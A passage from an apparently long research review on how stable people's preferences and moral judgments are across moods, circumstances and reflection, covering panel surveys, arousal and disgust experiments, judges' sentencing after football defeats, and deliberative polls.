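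Kiley and Vaisey conclude that only about 18 people showed evidence of lasting change. That count is probably too low, because the total would also be 147 if 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 had repeated their second answer by chance. Even 37 people would be less than 2% of the sample.

Lasting change was more common when something outside the person had changed or reinforced the new answer. Confidence in the executive branch shifted when a new president took office. Attitudes to gay rights changed during years of intense public debate. People who started going to church or bars often continued, presumably because they made friends there. On some questions, including political ideology and whether most people can be trusted, there was no evidence of lasting change after the age of 30.

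In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) fitted models to all three answers instead of just predicting the last one. They analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and panel. The settled-baseline account fitted better in 71% of these and the lasting-change account in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. The lasting-change account fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which asked whether people read a newspaper, go to bars or have a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the home until someone removes it, so changes in the answer should last.

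These results make it unlikely that most changes in people's attitudes are steps towards a better-considered view. If they were, far more of them should have lasted. But we would expect attitudes to return to baseline both after a mood lifts and after a slip, and neither diaries nor surveys can distinguish the two. Stable national averages also don't rule out a strong mood effect that is similar across people. If grief moved everyone's answers in the same direction but only a few respondents were grieving during each survey, the average would hardly change.

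It is also unclear what a baseline consists of. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, which covers 544 questions from ten panels, raises the question of whether people with settled answers hold durable opinions or construct an answer each time from stored considerations. The second possibility resembles Koriat's account of why people change their minds on close calls. On that account, Joan's baseline would be the answer her stored considerations usually support, and she might never have weighed them all together. Her reflective preference could then differ from her baseline, even if she returned to the baseline for years.

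Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, objects that the evidence for settled baselines comes from short panels. Longer panels increasingly show attitudes and values changing after major life transitions. Lersch uses six long-running panels to develop a model that allows for both early influences and later change. The two sets of findings may be compatible. Most people don't have a transition large enough to change their views on a given question in any four-year period, so a test on the whole sample could easily miss change in those who do. Joan's bereavement could be such a transition, but only her later answers would show whether it was.

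### The same attitude measured in different ways

Much of what looks like instability depends on how researchers ask the question. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on attitudes to risk from 579,114 people in 33 panels. The data came from 358 measures of three kinds: questions about how willing people were to take risks, questions about how often they did risky things such as drinking or smoking, and tasks such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst.

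The researchers fitted a model that separates random error from change over time. Reliability in this model is roughly the correlation expected between two measurements taken so close together that nothing real could have changed. It averaged 0.61 for questions about willingness, 0.60 for questions about frequency and only 0.25 for tasks. For comparison, *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* treats a correlation of 0.8 between sessions one to two weeks apart as evidence of a reliable measure.

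The figures for frequency ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for risks in the ethical domain. That low figure is a reason for caution in studies of moral preferences, although a count of risky acts also depends on how often people have the opportunity.

People's attitudes to risk look fairly consistent in questionnaires but hardly stable in lottery tasks. The tasks seem to contain more error, perhaps because people have to understand probabilities and make only a few choices. But questionnaire answers may also look steadier because the questions are about how people "generally" behave. People can then average over years of memories, which would hide any effect of their current mood. If someone asked Joan how generous she generally is, she might well give the same answer in June, November and February.

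The different kinds of measure also correlate only weakly with each other, at about 0.1 or lower on average. Given reliabilities of 0.61 for questionnaires and 0.25 for tasks, measurement error would still allow a correlation of up to 0.39 between them, so the two probably capture partly different things. Questionnaires may reflect how people see themselves, while a task may reflect how they handle one particular gamble.

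These figures are for risk only, and patience and generosity may be more or less stable. Finding out would take the same comparison between general questions and specific choices. Joan, for example, would be asked both how much she values helping strangers and what percentage she would give this month, because her answer about helping strangers could stay the same all year while the percentage went from 10 to 25 to 1.

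## Experiments and events that change a person's mood or situation

Researchers who use diaries and surveys have to wait for people's moods to change on their own, and when an answer changes, they can rarely tell whether a mood or a slip changed it. Experimenters can assign moods at random. If one group watches a comedy and another a dull documentary, both should make about as many slips, so any difference between their average answers comes from the films or from chance. Such experiments measure the common mood effect. Two people who share a mood will agree more closely than one person does across moods only if this effect is larger than the stable differences between people.

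### How large an effect has to be

Psychologists usually report the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers within a group. Suppose people are sad half the time and contented the other half. Their answers have a standard deviation of 10 points in each mood and average 10 points higher when they are sad, so *d* is 1. Each mood's average lies 5 points from the overall average, so the common mood effect has a variance of 5², or 25. This is a quarter of the variance within each mood, which is 10², or 100. When people spend equal time in each mood, the effect's variance is *d*²/4 times the variance within a mood.

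In the repeated-question studies and values surveys, stable differences between people made up very roughly half to two-thirds of the variance. If they make up half of the variance within a mood, *d* must exceed √2, or about 1.4, for the common mood effect to account for more variance than they do. If they make up two-thirds, *d* must exceed 1.6. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.8 large, but it gives the common mood effect a variance of only 0.16, about a third of what the lower threshold requires.

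How large a mood's effect must be to outweigh the stable differences between people depends on which moments are compared. If everyone reacts alike and a researcher always compares a person's sad answer with the same person's contented one, a *d* of 1 is enough. Randomly chosen moments require a larger effect, because two of them would fall in the same mood half the time. Rare moods require much larger effects, because the variance from a mood that takes up a fraction *f* of people's time is *f*(1 − *f*)*d*². A mood that people are in 5% of the time would need a *d* above 3.2.

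### Hunger, craving and sexual arousal

The economist George Loewenstein has long studied bodily states that seem to take over what a person wants. In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) used these states to explain why people knowingly act against their own interests. He later described a "hot-cold empathy gap". People in a calm, or cold, state underestimate how much hunger, pain or craving will change their preferences, and people in a hot state overestimate how long their current preferences will last.

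*The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) reviews several examples. Hungry people were more likely than people who had just eaten to choose a high-calorie snack for a set time in the future. When people predicted how they would feel if they were lost without food or water, those who had just exercised expected thirst to trouble them more than those who were about to exercise did. Heroin users valued getting an extra dose in a week about twice as highly before their maintenance dose as after it. The Decision Lab's *The Empathy Gap* describes a similar result for pain, in which the people most affected by the pain asked for the most money to endure it a week later.

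A doubling can't be converted to *d* without knowing how much the users' valuations differed from one another. If some users would pay ten times as much as others, a craving that doubles what everyone would pay might still leave most of them in the same order.

Ariely and Loewenstein's own experiment does allow the conversion. They gave 35 male Berkeley students laptops to use at home and asked them questions about sex, to be answered on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). In the hot condition, the men masturbated while looking at erotic photographs, and the program accepted answers only while they rated their arousal at 75% or higher. Twenty-four men answered in both states, at least a day apart.

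The values of *d* below come from the published averages and spreads. Ariely and Loewenstein label the spreads as standard deviations, but the spreads fit the paper's significance tests only if they are standard errors, so the calculation multiplies them by √24 to convert them to standard deviations.

| Question | Calm | Aroused | *d* | *d*²/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a date to a fancy restaurant to improve the chance of sex? | 55 | 70 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
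| Encourage a date to drink for the same reason? | 46 | 63 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| Tell a woman he loved her for the same reason? | 30 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Keep trying after a date says no? | 20 | 45 | 1.3 | 0.43 |
| Slip a woman a drug to improve the chance of sex? | 5 | 26 | 1.4 | 0.47 |
| Use a condom even if she might change her mind meanwhile? | 86 | 60 | 1.4 | 0.50 |

On the last two questions, the effect of arousal is nearly as large as that of stable differences between the men, if those differences make up half the variance. These effects are among the largest in this literature, and two of the three largest concern serious wrongs against another person.

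Arousal hardly affected the men's factual beliefs. They gave about the same answers on whether withdrawal prevents pregnancy and whether a good friend could give them an infection, but their answers to all four questions about condoms changed. The men apparently knew the same things in both states and weighed them differently, so more information would probably not have removed the difference. This is a difficulty for theories that define a person's true preference as what they would want if fully informed.

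The men's answers also became less spread out during arousal on four of the five questions about dubious ways of obtaining sex. On the question about encouraging a date to drink, the standard deviation fell from about 28 points to 14. When a state moves people towards a common answer, two people in that state agree more closely than they would when calm, as the conjecture about shared moods suggests.

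The results are limited because the men only predicted their behaviour. Arousal may have made them more candid instead of changing what they wanted. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that candour should have had the greatest effect on embarrassing questions, whereas arousal affected embarrassing and ordinary questions about equally. The sample was also small, and small studies that attract attention often overstate an effect. *Love on the Brain*, a later thesis that included women and compared arousal with anger and amusement, reports a smaller effect of arousal on sexual decisions. Crosby et al. (2021) cite further studies in which aroused people were less inclined to use condoms.

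People spend little of the day highly aroused. If a man is in that state 5% of the time, even the original *d* of 1.4 gives the common mood effect a variance of about 0.09, far below the 0.5 needed. Arousal would then do little to make his answers differ between two random moments, though it could be the main influence in the few moments when he decides whether to use a condom.

The change also seems to have been temporary. Twelve of the men answered while calm, then while aroused, then while calm again, and their two sets of calm answers did not differ significantly. A test of only twelve men could have missed a modest lasting change, but there was no sign that they had learned anything while aroused that changed their calm answers. In Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022), Loewenstein says that people keep mispredicting their behaviour in hot states however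 often they have been through them.

People can also misjudge how much a past state influenced their behaviour. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* reports experiments in which people who were tired, for example, attributed past behaviour mainly to bodily drives, while people who weren't tired looked for other explanations, even when the behaviour was their own. So having Joan look back on November from a calm day in June may not settle her question. She may remember what she said about giving but underestimate how strongly grief affected it. Looking back on June while grieving could distort her view in a different way.

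### Milder moods and moral judgment

Most experiments on moral judgment induce much weaker feelings. In *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment*, a well-known example, Valdesolo and DeSteno showed 79 people five minutes of either the comedy programme *Saturday Night Live* or a documentary about a Spanish village. They then asked each person whether it would be appropriate to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Ten of the 41 people who watched the comedy said yes, compared with 3 of the 38 who watched the documentary.

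The explanation was that pushing someone produces a flash of revulsion, and that a good mood from an unrelated source weakens it. As that explanation predicts, the comedy made no difference to a version of the dilemma in which nobody has to push anyone.

The odds of approving were 3.8 times as high after the comedy as after the documentary, but the difference of 16 percentage points corresponds to a *d* of only about 0.5. If people spent half their time in each mood, the variance from the mood effect they share would be about 5% of the variance within a mood. The evidence for this effect is fragile, because the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more person in the documentary group had approved.

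Researchers have tested disgust far more thoroughly, examining whether an unrelated foul smell or bitter taste makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished experiments and found an average *d* of 0.11, which fell to −0.01 after they adjusted for journals' preference for positive results. At a *d* of 0.11, the variance due to disgust is about 0.3% of the variance in judgments within a mood.

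In a 2011 experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz with 57 participants, people who drank Swedish Bitters, a herbal digestive remedy, judged six acts such as shoplifting and bribe-taking more harshly than people who drank water, with a *d* of 1.09. With an effect that large, the variance due to disgust would be about 30% of the variance within a mood. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in eleven studies, reported in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*. Judgments were harshest after fruit punch, the pleasant drink, averaging 71.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 70.7 after bitters and 68.9 after water. The difference between bitters and water is a *d* of roughly 0.12.

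Participants rated the bitters 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness and the water 1.4, but their disgust barely affected their moral judgments. A weak manipulation therefore can't explain the failure.

A newer review, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), gives the original claim more support. It reports an average effect of 0.30 across 61 studies of passing disgust, with little sign of publication bias. However, it included only peer-reviewed studies, and their results varied enormously. When a study measured several kinds of wrongdoing, the reviewers also chose which to include partly by what their theory predicted. Landy and Goodwin's lower figure therefore seems the better guide, especially since the large replication had a similar result. The choice between the two figures matters little here, because even an effect of 0.30 would account for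 only about 2% of the variance.

How easily a person is disgusted in general predicts their moral judgments better than passing disgust does. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 between this trait and moral judgment in data from 72,443 people, so the trait accounts for about 5% of the variance. The difference suggests that any connection between disgust and morality lies mostly in lasting differences between people and much less in momentary disgust, such as at a bad smell. The correlation doesn't prove that disgust causes harsher judgments, since strict people may also notice more to be disgusted by.

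A change of circumstance can affect someone's answer without changing their mood. For example, psychologists have reported that people are more likely to approve of pushing the man when they read the dilemma in a foreign language than in their own. One proposed explanation is that a foreign language feels less emotional. Even if a foreign language doubled approval from 20% to 40%, and people spent half their time in each language, language would account for only about 5% of the variance in answers.

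In *Brief Changes to the Situation Don't Have Much Impact on Judgments* (2024), the philosopher Joshua Knobe argues from results like these that people's judgments stay much the same whether experimenters try to make them more emotional or more thoughtful. He suggests this is because the changes are brief, not because experimenters chose the wrong emotion. An ordinary person who had all of Knobe's emotions for a day wouldn't start doing philosophy that afternoon, but twenty years of those emotions might well lead them to it.

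We can learn little from the effect of a sad film about how burying her brother affects Joan, because that effect lasts for months and changes what she thinks about all day. But if feelings shape judgment mainly by accumulating over years, much of their influence will appear as a stable difference between Joan and Martin, and comparatively little as a change in Joan between June and November.

### Emotions and risk in a German panel

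Panel surveys can track longer-lasting feelings, which most laboratories cannot study. Meier (2021), in *Emotions and Risk Attitudes*, analysed 169,964 answers that 34,176 people in Germany gave between 2008 and 2016. Respondents rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and reported how often they had felt happy, sad, angry or afraid in the past four weeks.

People's answers had a standard deviation of 1.4 points around their own averages, compared with 2.3 points across the whole sample. The 1.4 is slightly too low because each average comes from only about five answers. After correcting for this, about 46% of the variance is within people, which fits the correlation of 0.58 between answers a year apart. There was therefore plenty of variation within people that emotions could have explained.

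Moods explained very little of the variation in willingness to take risks. Meier rescaled the risk measure to 100 points and compared each person's answers across years. A one-point rise on a five-point happiness index was associated with a rise of 0.9 points in willingness to take risks. A one-point rise in anger was associated with a rise of 0.25 points, and a one-point rise in fear with a fall of 0.5. Moving from the lowest possible happiness to the highest would therefore change the answer by 3.6 points, a *d* of about 0.16. Even if these two extremes were equally common, the difference between them would account for less than 1% of the variance.

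Meier calls the relationships large because a typical difference in happiness went with a bigger change in risk-taking than an extra €2,000 of monthly household income did. But income's association with risk-taking was itself tiny, so the comparison doesn't show that the relationships are large. The estimates may be too small, though, because the survey asked about the past four weeks. Someone who was badly frightened on the day of the interview might truthfully have answered that they had rarely felt fear that month. Still, the effect of happiness could be several times larger and remain far short of 1.4.

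Before Meier accounted for stable differences between people, one more point of happiness went with 3.9 more points of willingness to take risks, about four times the figure within a person. Cheerful people take more risks than gloomy people, but most of that difference remains when the gloomy people become more cheerful.

Meier also studied people who had lost a parent or a child. Their willingness to take risks did not change before the death but fell around the time of it, and the fall did not follow changes in income or employment. The analysis compared the period of the death with the years after it, so it measured the part of the change that later faded. This is the closest evidence to Joan's bereavement, although it concerns risk-taking and not generosity. In an earlier version of the work, *Emotions, Risk Attitudes, and Patience* (2019), Meier found that people's patience also changed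 with their emotions.

The opposite effects of anger and fear may explain why earlier research on bad moods looked contradictory. Meier reviews studies in which people took fewer risks after electric shocks, a horror film or reminders of violence, and others in which disappointed sports fans behaved more recklessly. The people in the first studies were presumably afraid, and the sports fans angry. A researcher who recorded only that people felt bad would average the two effects and might conclude that feelings don't matter.

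### Judges after a football defeat

Mood might have less influence when trained people deliberate over a serious decision. Eren and Mocan (2018) tested this in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, using the cases of 9,234 first-time young offenders sentenced by 209 Louisiana judges between 1996 and 2012. Louisiana State University's football team has a devoted following in the state. Eren and Mocan used betting odds to identify games the team lost despite being expected to win by at least four points, which happened on 14 Saturdays.

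In the week after such a defeat, sentences were about 32 days longer, 6% above the average of 514 days. Unexpected wins had no clear effect, nor did defeats in games that had looked close. Defeats of other prominent teams made no difference, and neither did the following Saturday's result, which the judges couldn't have known. Unexpected defeats didn't affect whether judges chose custody or probation. Eren and Mocan found some evidence that most of the extra time fell on black defendants, although sentences didn't differ by race in other weeks.

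An extra month because of a football result is a real injustice to a teenager, but it is a minor source of variation in sentences. Sentences had a standard deviation of 339 days, which makes *d* about 0.09. Much of that spread reflects differences between offences, so a fairer comparison uses a single offence. For simple battery, the standard deviation was 194 days, and *d* would be about 0.16 if the defeat added the same 32 days. In both cases, the shared mood effect would account for less than 1% of the variance even if half of all weeks followed an upset.

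Eren and Mocan mention a better-known claim, that judges grant parole more readily after a meal. Critics have questioned whether those cases were heard in random order, which weakens the evidence that hunger affected the rulings.

Football is only one of many things that could put a judge in a bad mood. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, proposed a way to divide up all the unwanted variation in professional judgment, which they call noise. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* sets out the three parts:

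- *Level noise* is the difference between people's average judgments, as when one judge is generally harsher than another.
- *Pattern noise* comes from people's differing responses to particular cases. Two judges might be equally harsh overall but disagree about which burglar deserves more.
- *Occasion noise* is the difference between one person's judgments of the same case at different times, such as a radiologist who reads the same scan differently on another day.

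In this report's terms, level noise is the person effect, while occasion noise combines mood effects and error. Stable pattern noise is also a difference between people, but it can't appear when researchers ask about only one case.

*Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise'* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes the effects of mood, fatigue and weather on judges as "modest but detectable". Differences between judges are much larger. In a 1981 study quoted in Simple Justice's *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021), 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average, according to the copy of the essay posted by the Chile California Council. The football effect, a 6% increase, would add about five months to a seven-year sentence.

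The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 3.5 years includes the effect of whatever mood each judge was in, while the football effect isolates a single cause of bad moods. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* also warns that short written cases with nothing at stake are a poor model of real sentencing, and that mixed samples make it hard to separate noise from systematic differences such as experience. Measuring occasion noise properly would require judges to sentence the same case twice without recognising it. But moods would have to affect sentences far more than a football defeat does to match the difference between one judge and another.

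Calling the variation noise also assumes it is error. That assumption is reasonable for sentencing, where identical offenders should get the same sentence on any day. It is less clearly reasonable for Joan's giving, since she may have learned something from grief that she didn't know in June.

### When moods push people in opposite directions

Most of these small effects are averages over people who may react differently, so they can understate how much each person changes. Suppose sadness makes half of a town's residents give 10 percentage points more of their income and the other half 10 points less. An experimenter who saddens one random group and leaves another alone will find the same average in both and report a *d* of zero, even though sadness changed what everyone in the first group gave by 10 points.

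An experiment that puts each person in only one mood can't directly measure the person-by-mood interaction, which is how much a mood's effect differs from person to person. Researchers can only check whether groups chosen in advance react differently. Eren and Mocan compared judges by where they had studied. The football effect was stronger among those with a bachelor's degree from Louisiana State, about a third of the judges whose education was known, so the average of 32 days understates how much a devoted fan's sentences change.

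Two groups can even react to the same experiment in opposite ways. Salvo and colleagues describe an experiment in which a cleaning product reminded participants of cleanliness. The reminder led students to give higher ratings whether they judged an act as the person doing it or as an observer. Philosophers also gave higher ratings when they imagined doing the act, but lower ones as observers. Combining the two groups would have partly cancelled out their opposite reactions.

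Comparisons between groups work only if researchers guess the right trait, and they need large samples. In the original bitter-drink experiment, the effect was three times as large among conservatives (2.2) as among liberals (0.7), but the sample included only 19 conservatives and about 25 liberals. Ghelfi and colleagues' much larger project didn't find a consistent effect in either group, but it also had too few conservatives to rule out a moderate difference.

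Opposite reactions can also be detected indirectly, without guessing which trait predicts them. If a mood pushes some people up and others down, their answers should usually be more spread out, even when the average stays the same. In the bitter-drink studies, pushes of 10 points in either direction would have raised the standard deviation from about 14 to about 17. The standard deviation, pooled from the figures Ghelfi and colleagues report for each study, was 13.6 after bitters and 14.0 after water. Disgust therefore doesn't seem to have pushed people strongly in opposite directions. This check could miss such reactions if harsh judges became milder while mild ones became harsher, because the spread could then stay the same.

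The direct solution is to test the same people in more than one mood. Conte (2018) partly did this by having each participant make 100 choices between lotteries, with real money at stake, both before and after an attempt to change their feelings. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of stable differences between them. But with only one comparison per person, researchers can't distinguish an unusual reaction to a mood from an unusual day, so Senn would have every patient repeat the whole trial.

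In Ariely and Loewenstein's study, twelve men answered while calm, then aroused, then calm again. The difference between a man's two calm answers gives an estimate of measurement error, which researchers could subtract from the variation in how much arousal changed each man's answers. This calculation requires the original data because the published results are averages, and twelve men are too few for a precise estimate.

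The comedy and bitter-drink experiments lack even that, because each participant judged the cases in only one mood. Their results make it unlikely that mild, passing moods move most people's moral judgments far in the same direction. But Joan could still give more when she is sad while her neighbour gives less. If many pairs of people differ in this way, asking each person once will misrepresent them both. Asking both neighbours when they are sad would make their answers differ more, because they react to sadness in opposite ways.

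## Studies of what people prefer after reflecting

Careful thought might make the answers Joan gives in grief, fear and contentment more alike, or it might make her answers more like Martin's. A study has to measure both effects, because the second can be mistaken for the first.

Suppose nobody in a town has a lasting view, and everyone picks plan A 70% of the time. One person's answers on two occasions then match 58% of the time, as do the answers of two different people. If reflection leads everyone to pick plan A 90% of the time, both rates rise to 82%. Each person's answers have become more consistent only because everyone has moved towards the same answer.

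### Showing people their own contradictions

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students saw the same investments described in several ways. A two-stage gamble might appear as a tree, with a 50% chance at each fork, or as a list of final outcomes and their probabilities. In one example, 25% of students chose a particular investment when they saw trees, and 43% chose it when they saw lists.

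Students then reviewed, on a computer, the pairs of their choices that conflicted and answered whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. They could change one choice, change both or leave them alone. If their preferences were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, they could rank the options or decline to. The study also included questions about some pairs that already agreed, to check whether students were changing their answers just because someone had asked.

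Two to four weeks later, 237 students repeated the whole study, most with different sums of money. Across the two sessions, these students resolved 46% of the conflicts and 73% of the circles the computer showed them. They changed only 2% of the pairs that already agreed.

| | Before reconsidering | After reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| Possible conflicts that occurred, first session | 22.4% | 11.0% |
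| Possible conflicts that occurred, second session | 15.1% | 8.4% |
| Choices that matched between sessions | 68.1% | 72.2% |

Reconsidering removed about half of the conflicts within a session, but it reduced the differences between the two sessions much less. The share of choices that differed between sessions fell by about an eighth, from 31.9% to 27.8%. Among students who faced the same sums both times, it fell by about a fifth, from 27.5% to 22.3%. A student's choices could apparently be fairly consistent within each session and still differ between sessions.

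Just over a third of the first session's reduction in conflicts had disappeared by the start of the second session.

Benjamin and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about whether reflection makes different people's preferences more alike, because it wasn't designed to measure how often students agreed with each other. Their statistical estimates suggest that random error in the choices shrank by about 70% while average risk aversion stayed the same. But these estimates rest on the assumption that students' underlying risk aversion varies as much at the end of a session as at the beginning, so they can't be used to tell whether reconsidering narrowed that variation. In the choices where the riskier option is easiest to track, its popularity rose by only about 1.5 percentage points per session. A shift that small would hardly affect how often choices match, so the extra agreement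 between sessions probably doesn't come from everyone becoming more willing to take risks.

When students explained why they had resolved a conflict, they said 46% of the time that their first choice had been a mistake, and 38% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers take both explanations as signs that students were getting closer to their real preferences. The second is harder to interpret, because it would also be true if the questions had shaped students' preferences. Students who declined to rank options after choosing among them in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) said much more often that they didn't know what they preferred (46%) than that the options were equally good (15%).

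Some students chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had earlier passed up a safe one. These conflicts did not become rarer, occurring at a rate of 13.9% at the start of the first session and 14.2% at the end of the second. Passing up the safe investment made about as many students bolder as more cautious. If these conflicts were only random slips, they should have become less common, as slips did elsewhere, so this may be a small example of a circumstance moving people in opposite directions even after they have thought about it.

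### Whether people regard their contradictions as mistakes

Resolving a conflict counts as progress only if the person wanted to be consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore began by asking 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to obey. One rule was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Participants could use a rule to determine their choices between gambles, with real money at stake, or make the choices themselves. About 85% chose to use each of six standard rules, while only about 10% chose to use rules requiring the opposite.

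Participants then chose between gambles that earlier researchers had found likely to make people break these rules. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who hadn't broke it 24% of the time, so endorsing a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. The researchers then showed participants where they had broken rules they endorsed, 468 cases in all. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the contradiction as it was in 37%.

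Tiredness may explain some of those unresolved contradictions. In a version that charged participants $1 to choose for themselves, people left 33% of contradictions alone at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

Nielsen and Rehbeck ran only one session and picked gambles to provoke violations, so their experiment wasn't designed to show whether people's attitudes to risk became steadier or more alike. It does give some reason to doubt that revised choices are always reflective. In a follow-up with 500 people online, those who switched to the rule's choice made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who gave up the rule. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking switched in 36% of cases and gave up the rule in 17%, compared with 27% and 30% for people with above-average scores. Some participants may have resolved the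 conflict by deferring to a rule that sounded authoritative.

The result also varies a great deal between rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data, giving each person's answers about each rule equal weight. They found only two of the six rules for which people were clearly more willing to revise in favour of the standard rule than its opposite. One was the rule about A, B and C. Under the other, someone who picks A from three options should still pick A when one of the others is removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for this second rule, with smaller effects.

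For some of the other four rules, there are too few data to support a conclusion. For example, when people had contradicted themselves on the same pair of gambles, they revised to become consistent 79% of the time. But that figure is compared with one for the opposite rule, which participants had endorsed and then broken only seven times.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and got nearly the reverse result. They left out the opposite rules, whose presence might have made the standard ones look better than they are, and let people revisit all their choices, including those that broke no rule. They also showed the gambles side by side, so that people could see what they would have won with the other option. This gives people a reason to break a rule, because they might take a slightly worse gamble to avoid the regret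 of winning nothing when the other option would have paid €30.

Participants stood by about 70% of the rule violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify, and treated the other 30% as mistakes. The researchers could also classify about half of the participants. Of these, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake, and 52% deliberately broke at least one. So people still differed in which rules they accepted after everyone had the same chance to reconsider.

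Experiments also suggest that people's conclusions depend on how researchers prompt them to reflect. In a 1974 study that Benjamin and colleagues review, Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against one of the standard rules. People found the arguments against it more convincing, although in one of the two problems most of them chose as the rule required. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of identifying risky choices that people could improve and found that the methods identified different choices. If Joan reconsidered her giving with a consistency-checking program one week and a list of opposing arguments the next, she might reach different answers even if her mood stayed the same.

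### Philosophers and the order of cases

Professional philosophers might be expected to resist irrelevant influences, because they have years of practice at noticing when two cases are alike. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave them versions of the runaway trolley problem in different orders. The researchers also asked them to choose between two responses to a deadly disease, described either by how many people would be saved or by how many would die.

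The order of the cases and their wording both substantially affected philosophers' judgments, and philosophers were no less susceptible than academics in other fields. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the findings about order.

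Like mood, the order of the cases can have a substantial effect and still account for little of the variation in people's answers. Suppose that 50% of philosophers approve of an act when they read the cases in one order and 70% when they read them in the other. If half read each order, the order accounts for only about 4% of the variance, but at least one in five philosophers would have given a different verdict if they had read the cases in the other order.

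The experiment is also evidence against the idea that people can correct for an influence by pausing to think about how else the question might look. People who pause usually don't know which influence to look for. A philosopher who judges two trolley cases in a row may sincerely believe that the second seems wrong because of what happens in it, not because of its place in the sequence. Joan faces a similar difficulty if grief makes certain reasons feel weighty and she doesn't notice that grief is the cause.

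Some other ways of prompting reflection have done more to reduce the effect of wording. Benjamin and colleagues describe experiments in which ordinary participants wrote down their reasons before choosing between gambles with lives at stake. This eliminated the effect of describing outcomes as lives saved rather than lives lost in one experiment and reduced it in others. Writing down reasons may make people work out what a description implies, but it can also worsen decisions that depend on feelings they find hard to put into words, and Joan's decision may be one of these.

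### Deliberative polls

In laboratory studies, participants usually reflect alone for a few minutes on what they already know. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, give people more time, new information and others to argue with. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, then invite the same people to a meeting that often lasts a weekend. Participants read balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree. They then answer the original questions again. The best versions also survey a comparison group that didn't attend, since opinions may change for reasons unrelated to the meeting.

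In 2019, a poll called America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered voters for a weekend to discuss five national issues. Fishkin and colleagues reported that participants' policy views became considerably less polarised, and that about a year later participants still differed from the comparison group in how they voted. Deliberation can therefore have lasting effects, but the difference in voting doesn't show that participants kept the opinions they formed that weekend.

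The setting may also explain some of the agreement at the end of the weekend. Participants answer the final survey after several days together, when they probably feel attentive and well disposed towards people they had expected to dislike. Sharing these circumstances can make them agree more closely than they would at home. Surveying them again months later helps to separate this effect from a lasting change of view.

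Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean looked for a different kind of agreement in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). Suppose a town must decide whether its residents should give 1%, 10% or 25% of their income to foreign aid. People who see this as a question of how much to give can place the options on a line from less to more. Each has a favourite point and likes the options less the further they are from it, so someone whose favourite is 25% prefers 10% to 1%. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. When everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, majority votes between pairs of options can't form a cycle, such as 1% beating 10%, 10% beating 25%, and 25% beating 1%.

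Four researchers compared people's rankings before and after deliberative polls by finding the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a common ordering of the options along a line. That share tended to rise, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants came to see the question in the same terms, but they did not generally agree more about which option was best.

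The same could happen within one person. Joan might at first rank both 1% and 25% above 10% because 10% seems a feeble compromise. After careful thought in each mood, she might see the question as one of how much to give, and rank amounts lower the further they are from her favourite in either direction. Her favourite could still be 25% in grief and 1% in fear. Deliberation would have made each ranking easier to understand without bringing her answers in different moods closer together.

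### Whether preferences formed while deciding last

Reflection often ends in a decision, and deciding can itself change what a person seems to want. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to rate features of possible jobs, such as a short commute or a private office. The students then chose between two offers, one with a higher salary and more holiday, the other with a shorter commute and a private office.

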